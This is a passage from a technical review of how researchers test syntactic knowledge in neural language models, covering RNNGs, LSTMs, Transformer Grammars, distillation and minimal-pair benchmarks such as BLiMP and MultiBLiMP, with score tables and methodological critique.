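The syntax score is the percentage of items a model passes, averaged over the suites. The RNNG clearly outscored the LSTM, and architecture affected scores more than corpus size did. A regression that predicted the scores from both factors lost more accuracy without architecture than without corpus size. The RNNG also did about as well in every group as the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, which was trained on 90 million tokens. Corpus size had little effect overall, with the main exception of agreement, on which models trained on the smallest corpus did badly.

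The comparison is not very general because it covers a narrow range of data, from 1 to 42 million tokens. The best model in the study was GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had trained on far more text, 40 gigabytes from the web. It scored more than twice as high as the worst neural model, an LSTM. The researchers also did little tuning beyond the settings published for each architecture. The retrained LSTM of 2019 showed that better settings alone can raise the average agreement score by 16 points, so some of the gap between the LSTM and the RNNG may come from an undertrained LSTM.

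The Transformers trained on 14 and 42 million tokens scored about as high as the original GPT-2 with less than a hundredth of its training text. But they split words into the same pieces as the original, which OpenAI had derived from the much larger web corpus. Transformers given whole words instead still had good perplexity, but much lower syntax scores. The word pieces had evidently brought in information that the small corpora did not supply.

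Qian, Naseem and colleagues (2021) did not reproduce this result, even with these word pieces. In *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models*, they trained the same GPT-2 design on the same newswire corpus, and it scored 66.5% on the suites, compared with 80.8% for the original GPT-2. The two studies share two researchers, so the discrepancy probably comes from training settings rather than from how the tests were run. Either way, we cannot conclude that training text beyond 42 million tokens adds little.

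Five of the suites come in two versions, with and without extra words before the point of measurement. Adding these words changed the RNNG's score less than the ordered-neuron LSTM's, and GPT-2 XL was almost perfect on both versions. So a large sequential model could retain the relevant structure across the added words without building trees.

### Perplexity and the syntax score

The perplexities show how loosely word prediction and syntax scores go together:

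| Training tokens | 1 million | 5 million | 14 million | 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.2 | 65.5 | 59.1 | 57.1 |
| Ordered-neuron LSTM | 71.8 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| RNNG | 122.5 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 design | 529.9 | 183.1 | 37.0 | 32.1 |
| 5-gram | 240.2 | 158.6 | 125.6 | 106.1 |

On every corpus, the RNNG had a higher perplexity than the LSTM but better syntax scores. Comparisons along a row are less reliable, because the larger corpora had larger vocabularies, which make prediction harder. Apart from GPT-2 and the 5-gram model, Hu and colleagues found no simple relation between perplexity and syntax score once they held the amount of text constant.

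Qian and colleagues removed the differences in vocabulary and size by training only Transformers of one design. Some of these models predicted a parse along with the words. On a given corpus, all of them reached very similar perplexities, but their syntax scores differed widely.

Among the LSTMs of Gulordava and colleagues, which differed only in their settings, those with lower perplexity tended to be better at agreement. In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) ran the suites on twelve versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They trained three models on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words. Lower perplexity tended to go with better syntax across the four amounts, but there was no clear relation among models trained on the same amount.

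Two of the models trained on 100 million words differed by 15 points, and one of them scored higher than all three models trained on a billion words. In three of the six groups of suites, models with less training text did as well as or better than those with more. But three models are too few to establish or rule out a correlation between perplexity and syntax scores, especially as the released models were the ones with the lowest perplexities out of 10 or 25 attempts, which leaves little variation in perplexity. RoBERTa was tested on predicting sentences from left to right, but it had been trained to fill in hidden words.

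### A surprisal test that needs no syntax

Comparing surprisals shows that a model knows syntax only if a model without that knowledge would fail the test. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, showed that one published test did not meet this condition. In 2019, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen had briefly trained LSTMs on 20 more sentences of a single type, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers". Surprisal then fell more on new sentences of the same type than on sentences of six related types, which they took as evidence that the networks represent the types' structure. Their reasoning came from experiments in which people process a sentence more easily after reading others with the same structure.

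Kodner and Gupta repeated the test with models that predict each word from at most three preceding words. Surprisal again fell more for sentences of the same type in six of the seven cases. The result was also six of seven when they gave the original LSTMs the 20 sentences with the words in random order. Two cues can lower surprisal without any syntax. Word pairs such as "that the" distinguish some of the types, and sentences of the same type tend to have similar verbs and nouns because they have to make sense.

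The effects were smaller than in the original experiment, but the original had not specified how large an effect would have to be. The LSTMs had also learned from ordinary text, and only the 20 extra sentences were scrambled. The result therefore shows that the effect does not require syntax in those sentences, but leaves open whether the LSTMs had already learned syntax.

The objection applies less strongly to the suites of Hu and colleagues. They designed most of the suites so that a 5-gram model could not beat chance, and the one they trained scored near chance. The four versions of each item also share most of their words, so general similarity of vocabulary explains less. However, Hu and colleagues did not test models that know which words go together but ignore word order, and such knowledge could raise scores on the center-embedding suites.

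### How an RNNG builds a sentence

An RNNG generates a sentence through a series of actions. GEN adds a word, NT opens a phrase of a given type, and REDUCE closes the most recently opened phrase. The network keeps the unfinished sentence on a stack, a list where it adds and removes items only at the end. When it closes a phrase, it replaces the phrase's parts on the stack with a single vector. A small LSTM produces this vector by reading the parts' vectors in both directions, a step called composition.

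The table shows an RNNG processing "The keys to the cabinet" up to the verb. An open bracket marks an unfinished phrase (S for sentence, NP for noun phrase, PP for prepositional phrase, VP for verb phrase), and square brackets enclose words that the network has composed into a single vector.

| Actions | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Open S, NP and NP, generate "The" and "keys" | (S (NP (NP The keys |
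| Reduce | (S (NP [The keys] |
| Open PP, generate "to", open NP, generate "the" and "cabinet" | (S (NP [The keys] (PP to (NP the cabinet |
| Reduce three times | (S [The keys to the cabinet] |
| Open VP | (S [The keys to the cabinet] (VP |

A second LSTM reads the stack to predict the next action. Before the verb, the stack has only three entries, however long the subject is, and "cabinet" is no longer one of them. The network still has to learn to keep the plural number of "keys" in the composed vector and discard the singular number of "cabinet". The tree makes this easier because "keys" is nearer the top of the phrase than "cabinet". An earlier study by some of the same researchers found signs that composition gives most weight to a phrase's head.

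The stack also suits nested clauses, in which an LSTM has to store the grammatical number of two subjects at once. After "The keys that the man near the cabinet", the subject "the man near the cabinet" is a single entry at the top of the stack, just before the verb "holds". Once the relative clause is complete, the network composes it with "the keys", and the outer subject is next to its verb. But a network with a stack may not learn to use it this way. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, even recurrent networks with built-in stacks failed on nesting deeper than in their training data.

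The network assigns a probability to the words x and the tree y together. It is the product of the probabilities of the actions a₁, …, a_T:

p(x, y) = p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × … × p(a_T | a₁, …, a_T₋₁)

The probability of the words alone is the sum of p(x, y) over all possible trees. There are too many trees to add up, so researchers keep only the most probable partial trees at each word and sum over those. This makes the sum a little too low, and the search makes testing slow. Training is also slow because each sentence has a different tree, which makes it hard to process many sentences in parallel. Kuncoro and colleagues estimate that an RNNG can take ten times as long to train as a comparable LSTM.

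### The RNNG on sentences with four attractors

In 2018, Kuncoro and colleagues tested LSTMs of different sizes, and then RNNGs, on the Wikipedia agreement sentences of Linzen and colleagues. Increasing an LSTM from 50 to 150 units improved perplexity by only about 10% but considerably improved agreement across attractors. With 350 units, the error rate was 1.3% without attractors, 3.0% with one and 13.8% with four. A strong LSTM that read the text letter by letter had an error rate of 27.8% with four attractors, presumably because the subject is many more steps away from the verb.

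The researchers then trained an LSTM to generate the trees as part of its text, treating each bracket as another word, as in "(S (NP the hungry cat )NP (VP meows". This model made no fewer agreement errors than the plain LSTM. The RNNG learned from the same trees and had an error rate of 9.4% with four attractors, which suggests that composition, rather than the mere presence of brackets, reduced the errors.

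In that comparison, however, the trees at test time came from a parser that had read the whole sentence, including the verb, so the parse of the earlier words might have revealed the correct verb form. When Kuncoro and colleagues had the RNNG build its own trees from the words before the verb, the error rate fell further, to 7.1%, which is the 92.9% accuracy that later papers cite. The test set contains 561 sentences with four attractors, so the RNNG got about 40 wrong and the LSTM about 77.

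An RNNG can build a tree in different orders. The standard version opens a phrase before generating its words. A bottom-up version groups words into a phrase only after generating them, and a left-corner version opens a phrase after generating its first part.

| Errors with | LSTM | Top-down | Left-corner | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attractors | 5.8% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| 3 attractors | 9.6% | 7.8% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
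| 4 attractors | 14.1% | 8.9% | 9.9% | 9.7% |

Kuncoro and colleagues report that the top-down advantage with four attractors is statistically significant, but the difference is only four to six sentences. All three tree-building orders clearly beat the LSTM at four attractors but barely beat it at two.

They also found a flaw in the Wikipedia test. In about 80% of sentences with several attractors, the subject is the first noun, so a model could do well by remembering the first noun. Control sentences that broke this pattern showed that the LSTM had been relying on it. The low error rates of well-trained LSTMs on the original sentences with several attractors are therefore partly due to a shortcut that has little to do with syntax.

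### Training an LSTM on an RNNG's predictions

RNNGs are slow to train, so in 2019 Kuncoro and colleagues tried to transfer what an RNNG had learned to an LSTM. They used knowledge distillation, in which the predictions of one model (the teacher) serve as training targets for another (the student). They trained the RNNG on 600,000 Wikipedia sentences, about a fifth of the corpus of Gulordava and colleagues. Training it on the full corpus, with as many units as the LSTM had, would have taken over a month.

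On the test sentences of Marvin and Linzen, this RNNG averaged 95% for agreement, against 77% for an LSTM trained on the same fifth of the corpus and 87% for the retrained LSTM, which was trained on the whole corpus. The RNNG's lead over the first LSTM was largest across object relative clauses, where it scored 95% and the LSTM 54%. But the RNNG did worse than that LSTM on reflexives in sentences like "The bankers thought the pilot hurt himself", scoring 46% against 77%.

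Normally, an LSTM learns from one correct next word at a time. After "Parts of the river valley", the text continues with "have", and training pushes down the probability of every other word, including the equally grammatical "are". The distilled LSTM instead minimizes

−Σ_w [α t(w) + (1 − α) d(w)] log q(w)

where q(w) is the student's probability for word w, t(w) is the teacher's, and d(w) is 1 for the actual next word and 0 for all others. Suppose α is 0.5 and the RNNG gives "have" a probability of 0.10, "are" 0.20 and "is" 0.01. The targets are then 0.55, 0.10 and 0.005. The student learns from this one sentence that "are" would also have been possible and that "is" would not. From ordinary text, it could learn this only by comparing many sentences.

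To check whether trees were responsible for any improvement, the researchers trained another LSTM in the same way, but with an ordinary LSTM as its teacher.

| | LSTM | LSTM taught by an LSTM | LSTM taught by the RNNG | RNNG (a fifth of the text) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 53.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 | 92.3 | |
| Agreement, average | 87% | 88% | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Across an object relative | 77% | 81% | 84% | 95% | 85% |
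| Reflexives, average | 79% | 79% | 80% | 70% | 91% |
| Polarity items, average | 86% | 84% | 92% | 53% | 90% |
| All constructions | 85% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 88% |

The LSTM distilled from the RNNG had the highest overall score, despite its worse perplexity. Its lead over the plain LSTM is about 3 percentage points when calculated from the scores for each construction, slightly less than the difference between the rounded averages. Each figure is an average over ten networks. If the distilled networks varied as much as the plain ones, chance is very unlikely to explain the 3-point overall difference. However, it could plausibly explain the 7-point gain across object relatives, because scores on that construction vary so much between seeds.

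The results for polarity items deserve less weight. The RNNG scored only 28% on the simple pairs, but word frequency can outweigh grammar in those pairs. Leaving out both kinds of polarity pairs reduces the student's lead to 2.5 points.

There is also some evidence that distillation changed the LSTM's internal representations. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states correctly identified the type of phrase two levels above a word 83% of the time for the distilled network and 74% for the plain one. The student never received trees, but its teacher did, and for speed these came from a parser that had access to later words in the sentence. The student's training targets may therefore contain information that the preceding words alone could not provide, although at test time the student used only those words.

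### Trees in Transformers

The simplest way to give a Transformer trees is to have it generate brackets and words as a single sequence, as in the unsuccessful LSTM experiment of 2018. Qian and colleagues trained a model with the GPT-2 design this way on 42 million tokens. The syntax score rose from 66.5% to 72.3%, and to 74.8% when two attention heads in each layer were restricted according to the tree, one attending only inside the current phrase and the other only outside it. These models closed about half of the gap to the original GPT-2. Training the Transformer to predict pieces of the parse as an additional task took less computation but helped only slightly.

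In *Composition, Attention, or Both?*, Yoshida and Oseki (2022) separated the effects of brackets, composition and attention. They gave each model about 16.6 million parameters, trained it on the same newswire corpus with three random seeds, and tested it on SyntaxGym. Their own design composes phrases as an RNNG does but uses attention to read the stack.

| | Words only | Brackets as extra tokens | Brackets and composition |
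|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 56.6% | 72.5% | 81.1% (RNNG) |
| Attention | 48.1% | 75.4% | 83.8% |

Brackets alone accounted for most of the improvement, and composition added between 8 and 9 points in both rows. The benefit from brackets disagrees with the 2018 result, where brackets did not help an LSTM. The earlier test covered only agreement on Wikipedia, and its models were trained on about 3 million words, so brackets may help mainly with other constructions or with more training text. Yoshida and Oseki also infer from the results in different groups that composed vectors pass on a phrase's syntactic features but not its semantic ones.

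The size of these gains depends on how good the baseline is. The words-only Transformer here had three layers and did worse than the LSTM. Adding brackets improved it by 27 points, whereas the much larger Transformer of Qian and colleagues gained 6 points.

*Transformer Grammars* (Sartran, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model that performs composition without the RNNG's slow training. Each closing bracket occurs twice in the sequence. At the first copy, the model may attend only to the parts of the phrase that has just ended, and it combines them into one vector. At the second copy, and at every word and opening bracket, it may attend only to what is on the stack. The model can therefore use a finished phrase only through its vector. When it predicts "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are", it cannot attend directly to either noun. Because the tree determines in advance which positions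 may attend to which, the model can still process a whole training text in parallel.

On the suites of Hu and colleagues, a Transformer Grammar beat both a Transformer trained on words alone and one trained on words with brackets. It also beat Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models hundreds of times its size and trained on far more text, so scale had not removed the tree-building model's advantage at that point.

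However, the restriction made ordinary prediction worse. On single sentences, the Transformer Grammar had a better perplexity than the words-only Transformer, but a slightly worse one than the Transformer with brackets and unrestricted attention. Using a regression analysis, Sartran and colleagues traced this gap to copying. Texts often repeat words, and a model that cannot attend to the words inside earlier phrases has trouble repeating them. On whole documents, the Transformer Grammar did substantially worse than both other models, because it had only one vector for each preceding sentence. Sartran and colleagues conclude that long texts require a kind of memory that is partly independent of syntax.

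*Dependency Transformer Grammars* (Zhao, Lou and Tu, 2024) replaced phrase-structure trees with dependency trees, which link each word directly to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. These models outperformed the phrase-structure models in both word prediction and syntactic generalization.

### Trees at a billion parameters

*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a larger scale, with Transformers of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. It evaluated them on the syntax suites, on BLiMP, the large collection of minimal pairs, and on several tasks that require more general knowledge and reasoning.

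Their simplest tree model uses ordinary attention to generate bracketed sentences such as "(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)". The brackets make the text about 2.4 times as long, and each extra token gives the model another step of computation before the next word. An improvement might come from those steps rather than from syntax, so they included two kinds of control. One keeps the words in order but shuffles the brackets, as in "(S VP) Cats (VP chase S) mice". The other has no brackets and inserts one or two copies of a meaningless pause token after each word, which makes the text two or three times as long.

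The table gives the syntax score followed by the BLiMP score, both in percent. The "Doubled closing brackets" version uses the bracket sequence of Transformer Grammars but ordinary attention.

| | 100 million | 500 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 69.8 / 70.8 | 80.9 / 72.3 | 88.0 / 79.7 |
| Words and brackets | 81.4 / 81.0 | 83.4 / 82.8 | 90.0 / 81.8 |
| Doubled closing brackets | 79.5 / 81.5 | 80.7 / 83.7 | 89.0 / 81.0 |
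| Shuffled brackets | 76.6 / 67.8 | | |
| One pause per word | 75.1 / 70.9 | 79.0 / 70.9 | 86.5 / 80.8 |
| Two pauses per word | 77.0 / 72.6 | 78.2 / 72.7 | 86.6 / 80.4 |

At 100 million parameters, brackets raised the syntax score by 11.6 points. Two pauses raised it by 7.2 and shuffled brackets by 6.8, so more than half of the gain did not require correct trees. On BLiMP, brackets raised the score by 10.2 points and two pauses by only 1.8, while shuffled brackets lowered it by 3, so the structure itself seems to matter there. The shuffled control is a little unfair, however, because the researchers tested that model on plain words after training it on text full of brackets.

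The advantage in the syntax score at 500 million parameters is small and depends on the training data. The percentages for the agreement group are based on 57 items, of which the words-only model passed 37 and the model with brackets 43. The overall score averages the six groups equally, so this six-item difference accounts for about two thirds of the 2.5-point gap. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained models of this size on the original version of their news corpus, which contained many repeated articles. Of those models, the one with brackets scored 63.1% on the suites and the words-only one 71.1%, although the model with brackets still led by 11 points on BLiMP.

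At a billion parameters, the model with brackets led the words-only model by 1.9 points on the suites and 2.1 on BLiMP. The pause models also improved on BLiMP but fell behind on the suites. Each score comes from one training run, and BLiMP scores differed by 1.6 points between seeds in another study, so the lead on BLiMP could be partly chance. The gap was smaller than at 500 million parameters, but model size may not be the reason, because the training data also changed. The billion-parameter models were trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text, over a hundred times as much as the news corpus used for the 500-million-parameter models, and the researchers warn that these different settings do not isolate the effect of scale.

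Outside syntax, the case for trees was weaker. Average accuracy on eleven question-answering and reasoning tasks was:

| Model with 1 billion parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Words only | 53.2% |
| Words and brackets | 53.6% |
| Doubled closing brackets | 55.9% |
| One pause per word | 55.2% |
| Two pauses per word | 55.8% |

The doubled brackets lengthen the text about as much as two pauses do, and the two models' averages are nearly equal. Each model did significantly better on one task, and they did not differ significantly on the other nine. The model with the best syntax scores did barely better than the model with words alone, and worse than the model with one pause per word. On these tasks, the extra computation appears to explain the gain, and better syntax did not lead to better answers.

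At a billion parameters, the words-only model passed 50 of the 57 agreement items, the model with brackets 49 and the one with doubled brackets 46. In the long-distance group, they scored 78.4%, 77.5% and 80.3%, in the same order. The lead of the model with brackets came from garden paths, center embedding and licensing. A plain Transformer of this size, trained on this much text, had therefore caught up on agreement, where the RNNG had once been far ahead.

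All the tree models at this size used ordinary attention. Wang and colleagues dropped the strict attention rules of Transformer Grammars because they made the smaller models worse at summarizing news articles and at predicting whole documents. Yet at 500 million parameters, the model with the strict rules passed 48 of the 57 agreement items, compared with 43 for the model with brackets alone and 37 for the model with plain words. Nobody has tested whether forced composition would still help with agreement at a billion parameters.

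## A broad benchmark of minimal pairs: BLiMP and its successors in other languages

Several of the comparisons so far have relied on average scores on BLiMP, the large English benchmark by Warstadt and colleagues. It covers much more of English grammar than tests of a single construction, but a model with a respectable average can still fail on long-range dependencies. The LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, for example, scored 74% on BLiMP's filler-gap category but only 14% on one of the long-distance sets within it.

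### 67 sets of a thousand pairs

BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, grouped into 12 categories. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled the slots from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words, compared with fewer than 200 in Marvin and Linzen's dataset. The two sentences in a pair are equally long and differ in one word or in word order. Scoring compares the probabilities a model assigns to the two whole sentences.

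To check the pairs, Warstadt and colleagues showed five from each set to crowdworkers and collected about 20 judgements per pair. They kept a set only if most people chose the intended sentence in at least four of the five pairs, and two sets failed. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of pairs, while individual judgements matched it 88.6% of the time. Comparisons with models use the lower figure as the "human" score, so a model that reaches it is about as accurate as a typical crowdworker but less accurate than the majority vote.

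### The first scores

The researchers tested two Transformers, Transformer-XL and GPT-2, and the LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues. Transformer-XL was trained on about as much Wikipedia text as the LSTM, and GPT-2 on an estimated 8 billion tokens of web text, roughly 80 times as much as Transformer-XL. In the examples, the word or sentence after the slash is ungrammatical.

| Category | Example | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
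|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 91.7 | 94.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 85.4 | 83.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 80.1 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 89.1 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
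| Ellipsis | … one important book and Stacey cleans a few / … one book and Stacey cleans a few important | 67.6 | 77.2 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 73.9 | 66.6 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Control and raising | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 67.0 | 71.5 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 73.2 | 69.5 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
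| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 73.5 | 74.7 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Polarity items | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 51.7 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 64.5 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 46.6 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 67 sets | | 69.8 | 69.6 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

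The LSTM and Transformer-XL had almost the same average score and tended to fail on the same sets (correlation 0.9). GPT-2's scores also hardly differed between the versions with 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the amount of training text mattered most.

They then retrained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on between 125,000 and 64 million tokens to measure how fast each category improves. Each doubling of the training data raised the LSTM's accuracy by about 6 points on reflexive agreement but only 0.4 on islands. If these trends continued, both models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on islands and polarity items. GPT-2's results already made that forecast doubtful. Its training text was about six doublings larger than Transformer-XL's. At Transformer-XL's rate of improvement, that should have added 2 or 3 points on islands, but GPT-2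 scored 22 points higher. The two models differ in other ways too, so the amount of text may not explain the whole gap. Still, as with the 2019 forecast for agreement, the trend in small models did not predict the performance of larger ones well.

### The sets that involve distance

Apart from the island sets, only about eight of the 67 sets put a relative clause or a distracting noun (an attractor) between the related words. Two of these test subject-verb agreement, with sentences like "The sisters who met Cheryl bake" and "The sisters of Cheryl bake". The attractor lowered accuracy by 20 points for the LSTM and 22 for GPT-2, but only 5 for Transformer-XL. GPT-2's 89% for subject-verb agreement, which is close to the human score, is an average of roughly 96% on the four sets without an attractor and 74% on the two with one.

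The other six are:

| Example | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves / herself | 59 | 100 | 86 |
| Those turtles that are boring April could not ever … / Those turtles that are not boring April could ever … | 23 | 95 | 81 |
| Only those doctors who Karla respects ever … / Those doctors who only Karla respects ever … | 36 | 85 | 72 |
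| Bruce knows that person that Dawn likes that argued … / Bruce knows who that person that Dawn likes argued … | 96 | 88 | 85 |
| Christina forgot that / who all plays that win worry Dana | 97 | 94 | 92 |
| Martin did find out what / that every cashier that shouldn't drink wore | 14 | 56 | 75 |

The last two rows are mirror images. "Worry Dana" has no gap, so the sentence needs "that", whereas the missing object of "wore" requires "what". Warstadt and colleagues take the LSTM's failure on the last set as a sign that it has no general rule connecting a question word with its gap. But a model that simply preferred "that" everywhere would score 100% on one set and 0% on the other. Averaging the two sets removes most of this bias:

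| Average of the two sets | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a relative clause | 50.5 | 70 | 64 | 76.5 | 87 |
| With a relative clause | 50.5 | 55.5 | 54 | 75 | 83.5 |

A few extra words lowered the accuracy of the LSTM and Transformer-XL nearly to that of the 5-gram model, which cannot connect the two words at all, while GPT-2 was almost unaffected. These averages may underestimate the LSTM, because a strong bias toward "that" can outweigh a real but weaker sensitivity to the gap. Wilcox and colleagues subtracted out such biases with their four-version comparison, and the same LSTM did much better.

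The island scores have the same weakness. The LSTM is at chance here, although the four-version comparison had found signs that it was sensitive to some islands. Warstadt and colleagues recommend the four-version design for a full assessment of islands. Scores also vary widely within the category, with GPT-2 at 91% on adverbial clauses ("Who has Colleen aggravated before kissing Judy?") but 35% on subject islands. One grammatical sentence in the subject-island test is "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed?" Individual people chose the grammatical sentence only 61% of the time, so a low score on subject islands is weak evidence that a model lacks the rule.

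### Later Transformers

Graichen and colleagues' review of 337 papers collects BLiMP scores from 25 of them, 11 of which report results by category. The median score is above 85% for each kind of agreement, but below 75% for islands, binding, polarity items, quantifiers, argument structure, and control and raising. The best model matches or exceeds the human score in 7 of the 11 categories compared. Models that do well in one category also tend to do well in the others, so the average score is a reasonable way to rank Transformers, though it is little guide to performance on any one construction.

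These medians describe papers published up to July 2025, not the models of 2026. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the review's results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. These models have the advantage of seeing later words. Graichen and colleagues also excluded recurrent networks, so the review cannot show whether those networks have kept up.

Averaging scores by category assumes that the sets in a category belong together. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that this is true of agreement but not of every other category. On average, two sets on determiner-noun agreement shared 69% of their most responsive units, and two sets on subject-verb agreement shared 40%. Sets on quantifiers or irregular forms shared hardly any.

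### Training without examples of the construction

A high BLiMP score may mean that a model has learned a rule, or only that its training text contained many similar sentences. The thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that distinguishes these explanations by deleting such sentences before training. To test agreement across a prepositional phrase ("A sketch of lights doesn't appear"), the researchers deleted every sentence whose subject contained such a phrase, which removed 18.5% of the Wikipedia text of Gulordava and colleagues. A network could still learn that "sketch" is the head of "a sketch of lights" from sentences where the phrase is an object, and that verbs agree with the head of their subject from simpler sentences.

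They made 15 filtered corpora in this way, and on each they trained five LSTMs and five Transformers with about 67 million parameters. The Transformers predicted ordinary text better, with an average perplexity of 47.1 against the LSTMs' 53.6. The Transformers scored 68.8% on the pairs that each filter targeted and the LSTMs scored 66.7%, not a significant difference. Filtering had lowered the Transformers' scores by 4.6 points and the LSTMs' by 5.4. Both kinds of network had evidently learned much of what they needed from the sentences that remained.

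The result does not show that the two architectures generalize equally well. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +6 points for the Transformers' lead. The averages also combine large differences in opposite directions:

| Accuracy before and after filtering | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 81% → 58% | 82% → 74% |
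| Agreement across a relative clause | 69% → 61% | 70% → 61% |

When the researchers removed polarity items after "only", as in "Only Bill would ever complain", the Transformers lost 29 points on such pairs and the LSTMs lost 7. The Transformers were clearly better than the LSTMs at extending agreement to an unseen prepositional phrase, but not to an unseen relative clause.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) also found that removing direct examples had no consistent effect on either architecture. Performance on question formation even seemed to improve, perhaps because the deleted sentences were unusually complex.

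What do the networks learn from instead? Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the answer with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training sentence were missing. Let f be a measure of the model's errors on a set of BLiMP pairs. Removing sentence i from N training sentences changes it by approximately

Δf ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

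where gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on that sentence, q is the gradient of f, and H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. If Δf is positive, the model would make more errors without the sentence. Because H is far too large to invert for a language model, the researchers used an approximation, and then tested the result by retraining.

For each of the same 15 constructions, Dai and colleagues set aside the direct examples and removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text. Accuracy on new pairs fell by 3 to 44 points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median of 12. Removing the sentences that mattered for a different construction lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The influential sentences often shared part of the construction's structure, and similar vocabulary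 explained little of their effect. Because Dai and colleagues used pairs from the same templates both to select the sentences and to test the retrained models, some of the sentences may help with peculiarities of BLiMP rather than with the rule.

### Agreement in 101 languages

MultiBLiMP covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, but it has more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages. A program finds a subject and its verb in text that linguists have annotated, then changes the verb's number, person or gender. This produces an error only if the language requires agreement. Dutch plural subjects take plural verbs about 99% of the time, but Turkish ones usually take singular verbs, which are also correct. Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted how often subjects and verbs matched in each language, and dropped the kinds of agreement that were optional. They also sampled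 the pairs so that long distances and attractors would be more common than in ordinary text.

The table groups the languages by their share of web text. "Low" is the least frequent 60% of languages, "middle" the next 30% and "high" the top 10%.

| | Low | Middle | High | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
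| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 74.4% | 84.6% | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Goldfish, 125 million | 88.0% | 95.6% | 95.9% | 96.4% |

Goldfish is a family of small models, each trained on at most a gigabyte of text in a single language. They exist for only 70 of the 101 languages, which inflates their "low" score. But on those 70 languages they averaged 93.8%, compared with 93.2% for Gemma and 92.6% for Llama. Among the Goldfish models, languages with more web text had no advantage. The languages on which large models do poorly are therefore mostly those with little training text, and there is no sign that their grammar is harder to learn.

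Graichen and colleagues found a similar pattern across 113 languages, where accuracy rose by about 7 points for each step on a scale of digital resources. However, 77% of their agreement results outside English BLiMP come from MultiBLiMP, so this is not independent confirmation.

Benchmarks for single languages include more constructions, but researchers have built them in such different ways that their scores are hard to compare. According to *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), the Chinese CLiMP has 16 sets of 1,000 pairs and uses a translation of BLiMP's vocabulary with additions for Chinese. The Japanese JBLiMP takes its pairs from linguistics articles. *RuBLiMP* (2024) introduces errors into existing Russian sentences and tries to exclude sentences that models may have seen in training.

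Such comparisons can omit long-range dependencies altogether. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of multilingual training, left out JBLiMP's long-range constructions because language models had scored as low as 17% on them. That is far below chance, so something in those sentences must have led the models to the wrong answer, perhaps word frequency, as with "that" in the English filler-gap sets. For most of its other languages, the study used MultiBLiMP, which it describes as fairly simple.

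### Short sentences, word pieces and odd meanings

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that BLiMP's sentences average fewer than ten tokens. Even in the "long-distance" example about the cashier, only three words separate the subject from its verb, compared with up to 15 in the agreement tests of 2016. BLiMP can therefore show that a relative clause disrupts a dependency, but not over how many words a model can maintain one.

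Tokenization also affects the scores. Jumelet and colleagues found that models err more often when the correct verb form has more word pieces than the wrong one. Each piece multiplies the sentence's probability by another number below 1. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* divides the log probability by the number of tokens, but this can create the opposite bias. If the correct sentence has a log probability of −30 over 10 tokens and the wrong one −32 over 11, the correct sentence has the higher total but the lower average, −3.00 compared with −2.91.

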